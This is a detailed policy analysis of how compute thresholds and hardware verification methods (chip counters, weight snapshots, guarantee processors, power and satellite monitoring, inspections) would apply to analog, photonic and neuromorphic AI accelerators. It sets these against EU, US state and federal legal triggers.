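The US Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, is the closest thing to a legal requirement for a meter, but it concerns where chips are rather than how much they compute. The original Senate bill (U.S. Congress) gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) offered the House a more flexible version, which gives the Secretary a year to require a mechanism that shows whether an exported chip has reached a forbidden destination. On-site audits, attestations by a reliable company and signals from the chip would all qualify.

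In the last of these, a trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the question, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

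The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether this is practical. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed this publicly.

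Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed the bill and related measures. Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that Congress was on course to pass the package within days.

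An analog accelerator could answer location checks as easily as a GPU, since the digital chip that controls it can hold the key and send the reply. It is less certain whether Huizenga's text would require it to. The text covers items under export-control entries 3A090 and 4A090 and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" ones, if their makers design or market them for data centres. A photonic processor sold for training AI models is arguably the functional equivalent of a GPU, even if it is too slow for 3A090. The text does not name 4A004, the entry most likely to cover a memristor array that trains in place. It also places no requirements on chips inside the United States and does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches or physical changes to hardware for location checks.

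### Usage counters

A usage counter adds up the operations a chip performs and reports the total to an authority. The chip signs each report with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. To prevent an old report from passing as a new one, the authority first sends a random number, which the chip includes in the signed report.

Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power, and it can sign reports about the firmware it is running. But engineers designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers them suitable for near-term domestic regulation, where operators cooperate, but weak against anyone determined to mislead a regulator.

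A stronger design, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation, and stops an essential circuit when the allowance runs out. With 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, the meter would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects the blocks would have to be larger to resist physical attack.

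A signed count shows how much a chip has computed, but not for which model. About 29,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Their counters would show the same total for one run of that size as for ten runs of 10²⁵ operations each. A regulator applying a threshold to a single model therefore needs other records that link chips to training runs, whatever the type of hardware.

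On an analog accelerator, an ordinary counter would record only the digital arithmetic. Designers could add counters where signals enter and leave the analog core, and multiply the counts by the number of operations each signal represents. Each output of a 128 by 128 photonic core is the sum of 128 products, so each conversion at the output represents 256 operations. For a memristor array of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, each output conversion represents 2,000 operations.

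A meter on the output converters of a memristor array would not count the weight updates, because the parallel update changes a million weights at once and produces no output. These updates account for two of the six operations per weight per token, so the array would also need a counter on the circuits that send the write pulses.

The table shows what these counters would record for the two hypothetical training runs that illustrated the legal definitions. Each run is equivalent to 2 × 10²⁶ digital operations. In the hybrid run, 128-by-128 photonic cores perform the forward pass and backpropagate the error, while digital chips compute the gradients. In the nearly all-analog run, memristor arrays perform almost all of the computation.

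| Counter | Hybrid run | Nearly all-analog run |
|---|---|---|
| Digital operations | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | Under 10²⁴ |
| Output conversions × operations per conversion | 5.2 × 10²³ × 256 = 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 6.7 × 10²² × 2,000 = 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Array updates × operations per update | None | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ × 2 million = 6.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ |

With counters in the right places, both machines give the correct total if each run uses its arrays fully. If a layer fills only 600 of an array's 1,000 rows, the meter counts all 1,000 and overstates the work by two-thirds. It also counts a product four times if the array reads it four times to average out noise. The meter's total is therefore an upper bound. A total below the threshold is enough to clear a developer, and a developer with a total above it could use the controller's logs to argue for a lower figure.

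The counters, the key and the signing circuit have to be digital. Lightmatter's package has 50 billion transistors, so it has room for them, and even Petrie's 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 per cent. A purely optical chip has no transistors to build a meter from, so the meter would have to sit in separate control electronics, and an inspector would need to know that the two belong together.

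Manufacturing flaws might help identify the optical chip. Ansari mentions physical unclonable functions, which identify a chip by small random differences from manufacturing, though the technique needs more research. Analog chips, including the one from Nokia Bell Labs, have many such differences. The control electronics could measure the pattern of these differences at a fixed temperature and use it to recognise the optical chip attached to them.

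### Weight snapshots and partial retraining

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme that checks both what chips trained and how much they computed. As Ansari summarises it, firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights and calculates its hash, a short code that changes completely if one bit of the snapshot changes. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the authority trusts. Inspectors later compare the logs from a sample of chips with the developer's account of the training run.

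The check relies on an earlier idea called proof-of-learning. A verifier loads one snapshot, repeats the next stretch of training with the same data and compares the result with the next snapshot. A match is strong evidence that the developer trained the model as declared. The verifier has to repeat only a few stretches, which takes far less computation than repeating the whole run.

Sampling also keeps the number of chips manageable. If 1 per cent of the chips in a data centre did undeclared work, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with probability

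1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

This holds for any type of chip that keeps a log. But the protocols are immature. Shavit left a provably secure and efficient version to future work and suggested that developers and verifiers run the checks on a neutral cluster that both trust.

Even GPUs do not always repeat a calculation exactly, because rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition. If a computer that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Parallel chips may add numbers in a different order each time, so a retraining check on GPUs needs either some tolerance or software that keeps the order the same, but software cannot remove the noise in an analog current.

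The verifier can still test for statistical agreement. Suppose that during one stretch of training, the data move each weight by an amount of typical size s, and noise moves it by a random amount of typical size n. Two honest repetitions share the first part but not the second. Across all the weights, the correlation between their changes is

s² / (s² + n²).

If noise and data have equally large effects, the correlation between honest repetitions of a run is 0.5. Two unrelated runs have a correlation near zero, and with a million independent weights, chance alone would rarely push it above 0.003. Even if noise is ten times as large as the effect of the data, honest repetitions have a correlation of about 0.01, which is still easy to distinguish from chance, so noise alone does not rule out retraining checks.

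The main difficulty is that errors do not stay independent. In a deep network, a small difference early in a stretch of training changes the later gradients, so two honest repetitions drift apart. More frequent snapshots would limit this drift. Fixed differences between devices are worse because they do not average out. A verifier who repeats the training on another chip would first have to measure and correct for them.

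A check that tolerates more variation between honest runs will also miss larger departures from the declared training. Regulators would have to set the tolerance from repeated honest runs on each type of hardware, and no analog machine is large enough to perform those runs at a relevant scale.

Taking the snapshot itself is easy for the photonic chips built so far, because a digital controller already holds the weights. A memristor array may hold the only copy of its weights, but its controller can read them with the circuit it uses for the forward pass. The controller applies a voltage to a single row, and the resulting currents depend only on the weights in that row.

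An array of 1,000 rows needs 1,000 such readings, which take about as long as 1,000 forward passes. If the array makes a million passes between snapshots, the readings add only 0.1 per cent to the running time. A machine can read all its arrays at the same time, so a snapshot of a larger model does not take much longer.

Hashes are harder to use because noise makes each reading of a device slightly different, so two snapshots of the same array have completely different hashes. A hash can still prove that a stored snapshot has not changed since the chip recorded it. To confirm that the snapshot describes the array, an inspector would have to read the devices again and check that the two sets of readings match within a tolerance. The inspector should do this soon after the snapshot, before the conductances drift.

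To repeat a stretch of training on the array, the verifier would also have to write the old weights back, which is slow because each device needs repeated checking and correction. Simulating the stretch on GPUs might be easier, and in the bear experiment it was far quicker than the physical run. But the simulation would have to include that array's particular flaws, or the verifier would have to accept an even looser match.

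### Recognising training from its signals

Cloud providers can often recognise AI training without looking at a customer's code or data. They can train software to classify jobs by their power use, network traffic and load on the processor cores and memory. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures on data from an MIT supercomputer.

This shows only that a job resembles training, and when training is rare, most flagged jobs may be something else even at 95 per cent accuracy. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training and that the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each group. It flags 95 training jobs and 495 others, so only about one flagged job in six is training. Accuracy falls when a run is spread over several providers, and researchers have not systematically tested the software against customers who try to avoid recognition.

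Several of these signals would look different on analog hardware. RAND, a US research organisation, suggests in a study that the share of multiply-accumulates among all instructions could be used as a sign of AI work. In a photonic server, the digital processors would execute few multiply-accumulates because the optics do most of the multiplying. In a memristor machine, the weights stay in the arrays, so traffic to and from memory would be lower than on a GPU. Lasers and temperature controls may draw steady power whether or not a job is running, which would flatten the power signal. Network traffic is the signal most likely to stay the same, because groups of processors still have to combine their gradients after each batch.

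Memristors offer one signal of training that is clearer than anything on a GPU. Training requires pulses strong enough to change the conductances, while inference needs only weak reading voltages. A meter that recorded write pulses could distinguish the two, although occasional reprogramming to correct for drift would also register. Photonic processors lack this signal because they hold only a small part of a large model at a time and have to reload weights constantly, even for inference.

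A classifier for analog machines would need examples of large analog training runs, and none exist. A provider could start building one for hybrid machines sooner, by measuring smaller jobs and combining the digital signals with data on the converters' activity.

### A guarantee processor between the chip and the outside

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, by Petrie and colleagues. It places a "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. If someone breaks in, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable itself.

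The guarantee processor monitors the instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip. It can count operations without counting the same work twice and record hashes of the training data. It can also support statements about the run, including that certain operations did not take place. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect high physical security to take several years. Nobody has published how much the monitoring would slow the chip down.

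In a hybrid photonic accelerator, weights, inputs and outputs all travel between digital and optical parts, so nearly everything the guarantee processor needs would pass through it. It could also test the optics by recomputing a few outputs. Lightmatter's processor produces about 2.6 × 10¹¹ outputs per second. Checking one in a million would take 33 million multiply-accumulates per second, which a small digital processor could easily do. If the recomputed values agreed with the optical ones within the expected noise, the authority would know that the core was doing the multiplications its controller reported.

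In a memristor accelerator, the weights stay in the arrays, so the guarantee processor would have to read an array before it could recompute an output. Even less data would pass through the processor in a machine like the one Spall and colleagues built, where light travels from one layer to the next without becoming an electronic signal. The processor would receive only the inputs to the first layer and the outputs of the last.

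Counting would still be possible, because the number of physical weights is fixed when the machine is made. With 100 billion weights that each take part once per token, a machine trained by backpropagation reaches the American threshold after

10²⁶ / (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens.

A guarantee processor could count incoming training tokens and report when the run was approaching that number. If the network uses some weights several times per token, the processor could get the right total by counting the passes through each array.

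This count is based on the machine's design instead of observed arithmetic, so an inspector would have to open a sample of devices and verify that the arrays have the declared size and connections. Ansari argues that such hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering costs more than compliance or leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. By this standard, an analog accelerator in a sealed package is a reasonable candidate for metering.

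Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms for GPUs would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Analog accelerators could avoid much of that four-year rollout because there is no large stock of older machines to replace. Manufacturers could include meters in the first generation capable of frontier training, but current export rules and compute thresholds give them little reason to.

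### Power and cooling

Outside the chip, the simplest evidence of a large training run is its electricity use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt per chip. The 29,000 H100s needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would therefore draw about 29 megawatts.

The run would be more conspicuous on present photonic hardware. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the necessary Lightmatter processors would draw 35 megawatts, not counting host computers and cooling. Future hardware might be much more efficient, so the table shows the effect of 10-fold and 100-fold gains, either in the whole facility or only in the arithmetic. The arithmetic-only case assumes that arithmetic accounts for half the facility's electricity and that the rest, mainly for memory and data movement, stays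 the same.

| Hardware | Average power during the run | Clearly visible from satellites? |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 29 MW | Yes |
| 10-fold gain, arithmetic only | 16 MW | Yes |
| 100-fold gain, arithmetic only | 15 MW | Yes |
| 10-fold gain, whole facility | 2.9 MW | Doubtful |
| 100-fold gain, whole facility | 0.29 MW | No |

More efficient multiplication cannot hide a run as long as memory and data movement use as much power as they do now. Raising the efficiency gain in arithmetic from 10-fold to 100-fold saves only about 1 megawatt. A 100-fold gain across the whole facility could hide the run, because it would then draw only about twice as much power as the training of BLOOM, an earlier language model, which averaged 150 kilowatts for a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations.

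The last column of the table depends mainly on cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data centre typically has tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A 1-megawatt data centre needs only air-cooled chillers, which hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also have. A 100-kilowatt facility fits in a 12-metre container.

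A satellite-image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that even much larger facilities could escape detection if their owners concealed them.

Electricity records have a similar limit. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts. A steady load of 0.29 megawatts would also resemble that of many ordinary businesses. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or cryptocurrency mining, and Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring it would raise false alarms.

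Once a facility is known, its electricity meter is more useful. Erben and colleagues can compare two estimates of training compute for a GPU run, one from the hardware and one from the model, but for an analog machine the two largely repeat each other. Energy could provide an independent check. An inspector would run a known workload on the machine and measure the energy per operation, then divide the total energy of the training run by that figure. If the machine needs 0.5 picojoules per operation and the run used 5 gigawatt-hours, the estimate is

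(1.8 × 10¹³ joules) / (5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Idle time, other jobs, and a test workload that suits the hardware unusually well would each make the estimate too high. It would still be accurate enough to reveal a report that was wrong by a factor of ten.

### Purchases, records, inspections and staff

Sales records and company documents can show who owns most of the world's AI chips, but not always where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but its search for large data centres located only 15 per cent of the chips. Tracking new chips is feasible because few firms make the chips, the memory and the advanced packaging. No comparable inventory of analog accelerators exists. Manufacturers can also make photonic chips in older factories, so the assumption that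 nobody can build a secret factory is weaker for photonic chips than for frontier AI chips, although a factory able to supply a large training run would still be hard to hide.

However, the low speed of present photonic processors makes purchases easier to notice. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 55,000 servers with eight photonic processors each, roughly 15 times as many as with H100s. Hardly anyone else buys such equipment, so its few manufacturers would know who had placed an order of this size. Purchases would be less noticeable if photonic processors became faster and more common.

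Cloud providers already keep much of the data a regulator would want. For billing and fraud detection, they record which type of accelerator each customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the job takes. They could keep the same records for analog accelerators, although converting processor-hours into operations would require a separate formula. If a developer owns its hardware, no third party has these records.

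Inspectors can cover privately owned machines. Seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, while only four include on-chip verification and three include rerunning declared workloads. Inspections can start without new technology, but they take a lot of labour and do not provide continuous monitoring. Cameras and external measurements of power and network traffic can fill part of the gap, and they work on chips without built-in meters. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether external methods could cover every case. If doubts remain, the authority can have the hardware switched off, which works equally well for photonic chips, memristors and GPUs.

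An inspector would need some different expertise for an analog facility than for a digital one. The inspector could tell little from the number of accelerators without knowing the size of the arrays and the speed of their converters. The inspector could use the controllers' logs to find how many training examples the machine had processed, and the storage system to find how much data it had received.

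Staff may notice activity that instruments don't detect, and five of the eight proposals include whistleblower protection. A large analog training run would need specialists in optics or memristors as well as machine-learning engineers. Those specialists are scarce, and recruiting them would be hard to keep secret. But smaller facilities employ fewer people, so staff also become a weaker source of information as hardware becomes more efficient.

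### Optical hardware in the 2026 taxonomies

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most, including on-chip metering and proof of training, are among the least mature. Regulators can already use cloud records, inspections and coarse power monitoring. Cloud records work best within one country, while inspections and power monitoring could also help to verify a treaty. It may become too late to build anything stronger as chip manufacturing spreads to more countries, because governments could then no longer require meters through a handful of manufacturers. Ansari notes that the taxonomy does not systematically address optical computing, whose implications for governance "remain less explored". The taxonomy's feasibility ratings therefore apply to digital chips and may not apply to optical hardware.

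According to Koopmanschap and Barten, an agreement has to keep monitored facilities from breaking the rules, keep new chips from going to unmonitored facilities, and find the facilities that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as dangerous models need less compute, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

Efficient analog hardware would have the same effect even if that amount stayed constant. Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10,000 H100-equivalents and 10 megawatts as the same point on the scale, which is reasonable for today's GPUs. If analog machines used a hundredth of the power for the same work, 10 megawatts would correspond to a million H100-equivalents. A facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would then use no more power than the 100-kilowatt container.

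## Legal triggers that do not depend on counting operations

European law could cover a powerful analog-trained model even if nobody counted the operations in its training run, because the European Commission can act on the model's capabilities. California, New York and Illinois have no such rule. Their laws also consider a developer's revenue, but only if the developer has met the compute test. Some researchers would measure energy use and speed on unconventional hardware instead of counting operations. These measurements would make poor triggers for safety duties because they describe the machine more than the model running on it.

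### Capability tests in the AI Act

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Passing 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that it does. Under the European Commission's consolidated text, evidence can also come from "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", so a model with no agreed operation count can qualify on its test results.

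The model must first count as general-purpose. Under the Act's definition, this depends on whether it shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The 10²³ FLOP figure in the Commission's guidelines is only an indication that a model meets this definition. An analog-trained chatbot with the abilities of today's leading models would clearly meet it.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so someone has to measure how a model compares. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission (2025) published to help apply the Act, proposes doing this with existing benchmarks. Its method uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models.

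When two benchmarks share a common scale and models that do well on one tend to do well on the other, that combination is proportional to the plain average of the two scores. A model that scores 1.0 above the mean on one and 1.4 above it on the other would therefore rank by its average, 1.2. Its rank would be the same whether its developer had trained it on memristors or GPUs.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study in the series, proposes combining such a capability test with benchmarks for specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Many of those benchmarks are still in development. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a further study, which proposes measuring systemic risk by a model's reach, the number of people who use it. Reach is also independent of hardware, but it can't be measured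 until the developer releases the model.

### Who can designate a model, and when

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model acquiring high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will, whether or not the model meets the compute threshold. If the developer does not notify it, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel.

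The panel has 60 independent experts, and an alert requires a simple majority of members, or 31 votes on a full panel (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025). The alert must give a contact at the developer, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, which may include information the experts gathered themselves. It does not need an operation count. After an alert, the Commission can investigate, for example by requesting documents and evaluating the model.

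To designate a model, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces these criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of compute. The compute criterion is unusually helpful for analog hardware because the Commission can use a combination of other indicators, such as the estimated cost, duration and energy consumption of training.

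Energy use alone would be misleading, because H100s running at peak speed use about 2 gigawatt-hours for 10²⁵ operations, while chips a hundred times as efficient would use only 0.02. The parameter and data criteria are more reliable, because the Commission can use them to compare an analog-trained model directly with GPU-trained models of the same size.

Designation has one serious weakness, its timing. A developer who plans to exceed the compute threshold on GPUs knows this from the start and may have to notify the Commission before training begins. If nobody can count the operations in an analog run, the developer would have to predict the model's abilities instead. GPU developers can base such predictions on many smaller runs, but there are no comparable results for large analog runs, so the developer might not know the model's abilities until it had been trained and tested.

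The Commission would probably find out even later. Article 52 sets no deadline for designating a model that its developer has not reported, and outsiders can rarely run benchmarks on a model before its release. Until the Commission designated the model, the developer could avoid the extra duties to assess risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If the developer used the model only internally, the Commission might depend on a whistleblower to learn about it.

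The Commission's power to designate a model is a useful backstop because the decision is hard to undo, but it is a poor substitute for early notice. After designation, the developer must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give reasons that have arisen since the decision.

### Revenue tests and a federal capability test

The three state laws define a "frontier developer" as one that trains a model above the compute threshold, and a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the definitions in the three states as materially identical.

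The revenue test adds to the compute test rather than replacing it, because the amended RAISE Act text from the New York State Senate still requires a large frontier developer to be a frontier developer first. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* could suggest otherwise, since it describes the amendment as replacing a compute-based definition of a large developer with a revenue-based one.

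If a court counted only the signals at the edges of the arrays, as in the nearly all-analog example, a company whose only model was trained on memristor arrays would have used about 2 × 10²³ operations. It would be in neither tier, even with $10 billion in revenue. If the same company had also trained a GPU model above the threshold, it would be a large frontier developer, but its duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents would apply only to its frontier models, which would not include the analog one. Illinois encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text.

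Fine-tuning a model on analog hardware would not create the same gap, because the legal total includes the original training run. A model that crossed the threshold on GPUs remains a frontier model after its developer adapts it on other hardware.

New York briefly had a trigger that could have covered some models trained entirely on analog chips. The version of the RAISE Act signed in December 2025 included models made by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the smaller model had to cost more than $5 million in compute, and the larger one had to be a frontier model. The number of operations used to train the smaller model did not matter. The March 2026 amendments removed this provision.

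A legislature could let revenue alone trigger the duties, but a $500 million test would also cover supermarkets and banks that train no models, so it would need a second condition, such as spending on AI development. A revenue test would also miss small companies. CCIA, a technology industry association, argues that small developers can build risky models with capabilities similar to those of large ones. CCIA has an interest in this argument because its members include large technology companies, but the point matters for analog hardware because a start-up might well be the first to use it on a large scale.

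The federal government uses a capability-based trigger, but only in a voluntary scheme. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creates a category called "covered frontier model" that has no compute threshold. Agencies assess models' hacking abilities through classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.

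This test would apply equally to an analog-trained model, but only if its developer took part. The order expressly rules out a licensing requirement. Officials finalised the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models the framework covers among the unknowns, and called it a "de facto" licensing system.

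### Energy and latency per token

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that FLOP thresholds do not suit neuromorphic chips, which imitate features of the brain. Many such chips communicate through brief pulses, called spikes, and compute only when a spike arrives. The paper contends that energy per token and latency per token (the time taken to produce each token) reveal gains that FLOP-based rules miss.

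Their main evidence is a benchmark of IBM's NorthPole chip, with figures from IBM researchers. Both machines ran a language model with 3 billion weights.

| | NorthPole | NVIDIA H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cards | 16 | 1 |
| Texts processed at once | 28 | 1 |
| Precision of weights and activations | 4-bit and 4-bit | 4-bit and 16-bit |
| Total power (watts) | 672 | 700 |
| Tokens per second | 28,356 | 406 |
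| Latency per token (milliseconds) | 0.99 | 2.46 |
| Tokens per joule | 42.2 | 0.58 |

NorthPole produced about 73 times as many tokens per joule as the H100, but the comparison strongly favours NorthPole because the H100 worked on only one text at a time. The model needs about 6 billion operations per token, two for each weight. At 406 tokens per second, the H100 therefore performed about 2.4 trillion operations per second, or 0.25 per cent of its peak. It spent most of its time on other things, especially fetching weights from memory.

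A GPU can process many texts with each set of weights it fetches. If the H100 had processed 28 texts at once with no increase in power or latency, it would have produced 16 tokens per joule, and NorthPole's advantage would have shrunk to 2.6-fold. That is the best case for the H100, so NorthPole's advantage at equal batch size is probably between 2.6-fold and 73-fold.

Kashif and colleagues also suggest that NorthPole needs roughly a hundredth of the operations. This is hard to reconcile with the benchmark, in which both machines ran a dense transformer of the same size, where every weight is used to produce every token. NorthPole is a digital chip that multiplies low-precision integers, so one can count its operations in the usual way. It saves energy mainly by keeping the weights close to the circuits that use them, which reduces the energy per operation but not the number of operations.

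More importantly, the benchmark measures inference, while the legal thresholds are based on the total operations used in training. Running a finished model on a more efficient chip does not change how much compute its training took.

Energy per token would also mislead a safety regulator. In the table, the model uses 0.024 joules per token on NorthPole and 1.7 on the H100. A legal limit of 1 joule would therefore regulate the same model on one machine and exempt it on the other, although it could help a criminal equally well on both. On a single type of chip, a smaller and usually less capable model uses less energy per token, so a low figure could mean either a weak model or an efficient chip.

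The measurement is more useful for estimating how widely someone could use a model. At these rates, 10 megawatts would produce about 420 million tokens per second on NorthPole hardware but only 5.8 million on H100s processing one text at a time. A regulator concerned about thousands of copies running at once would want to know this throughput. Latency also matters because a faster system leaves people less time to intervene, but neither throughput nor latency measures what the model can do.

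Kashif and colleagues formally propose that makers of chips for small devices publish the energy used per inference on a standard benchmark. Their example is Intel's Loihi 2, which uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules on GPUs. The chip is therefore at least 4,000 times as efficient at this task, but the task poses no serious danger on either machine.

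They also propose a more promising measurement, the weight-change ratio:

weights changed during a period / total number of weights.

Many neuromorphic chips can raise a flag when a weight changes. If 2 million of a chip's 100 million weights changed over 10,000 inferences, the share of changed weights would be 2%. A sudden rise in this share could reveal that a supposedly finished model was still learning or that someone had tampered with it. The share does not measure how far the weights moved or how the changes affected the model, so a regulator would use it to decide when to test the model again.

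Some neuromorphic systems keep learning in use. Under the AI Act, training compute covers activities before deployment, so later learning adds nothing to the total under the Act. The state laws include modifications that "the developer applies", and a developer could argue that this excludes changes a device makes in a customer's hands. GPU-based models can also learn after release, but on chips that update their weights in place, such learning could take few resources and become routine.

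### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Most objections to compute thresholds are unrelated to new hardware. In a 2024 paper, the AI researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold only has to select models for closer study, and that evaluations can then determine which safeguards a model needs. For that selection, they prefer a crude measure available before training to a better one available later.

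*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* agrees that a threshold should be a filter, but gives several examples of what it can miss, all of them possible on GPUs. Specialised models can be dangerous with little training compute. When researchers repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery model, to look for toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Some techniques applied after training improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in compute would. Users can also get better results by asking a model the same question many times and choosing the best answer.

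Better algorithms weaken the proxy too. According to the same article, research on language models finds that they contribute the equivalent of a doubling of compute about every nine months. One response is to measure effective compute, which adjusts the operation count for these gains:

effective compute = operations × efficiency relative to a reference method.

At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations with algorithms two years newer than the reference would have an effective compute of about 6.3 × 10²⁵. Noisy analog hardware would have an efficiency below 1.

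Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. It is even harder to measure for analog hardware, because developers would have to train comparable models on analog and digital machines to compare their efficiency, and the result might not hold at a larger scale. Effective compute also starts with an operation count, so it does not help when nobody agrees on that count.

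The debate has since moved toward capability tests. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026), Maldonado argues that the American threshold has no strong technical basis. She notes that Grok 3 was the first model to cross 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025, and that Epoch AI projects more than 200 such models by 2030. She wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

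Such a definition would treat analog and digital models alike, and it would handle distillation better than a compute threshold. However, it would not answer Heim and Koessler's point about timing, because a government still needs some reason to examine a particular developer before the model exists.

Energy-efficient hardware affects this dispute differently from better algorithms because it makes each operation cheaper, whereas algorithms can reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability. If photonic chips cut the cost of a 10²⁶-operation run from $70 million to $7 million, more developers would cross the threshold, provided the law counted the chips' operations. The narrower problems specific to analog hardware are whether physical processes count as operations, how to convert them into a number, and how much noise reduces their value.

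The table compares the possible triggers, including those that so far exist only as proposals.

| Trigger | When it can apply | How easy it is to measure | Dependence on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Before training | Easy for GPUs, disputed for some analog methods | High if only digital operations count |
| EU capability test | Usually after training | Benchmarks exist, but the cut-off requires judgement | None |
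| EU designation | Once the Commission learns of the model | Commission weighs several criteria | Low, though cost and energy vary |
| State revenue test | Each year, for developers that meet the compute test | Easy | Same as the compute threshold |
| Federal cyber test | Before release, if the developer takes part | Classified tests | None |
| Number of users | After release | Harder if people can download the model | None |
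| Energy or latency per token | Once the model is running | Easy under fixed conditions | Very high |
| Weight-change ratio | While the system is in use | Easy if the chip flags changes | High |
| Effective compute | After comparison with other models | Hard | Needs an operation count and an efficiency estimate |

Before a training run starts, a developer using analog hardware could report the planned number of weights, amount of data and budget. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use these figures to help judge an existing model, but neither the Act nor the state laws treat them alone as a trigger.
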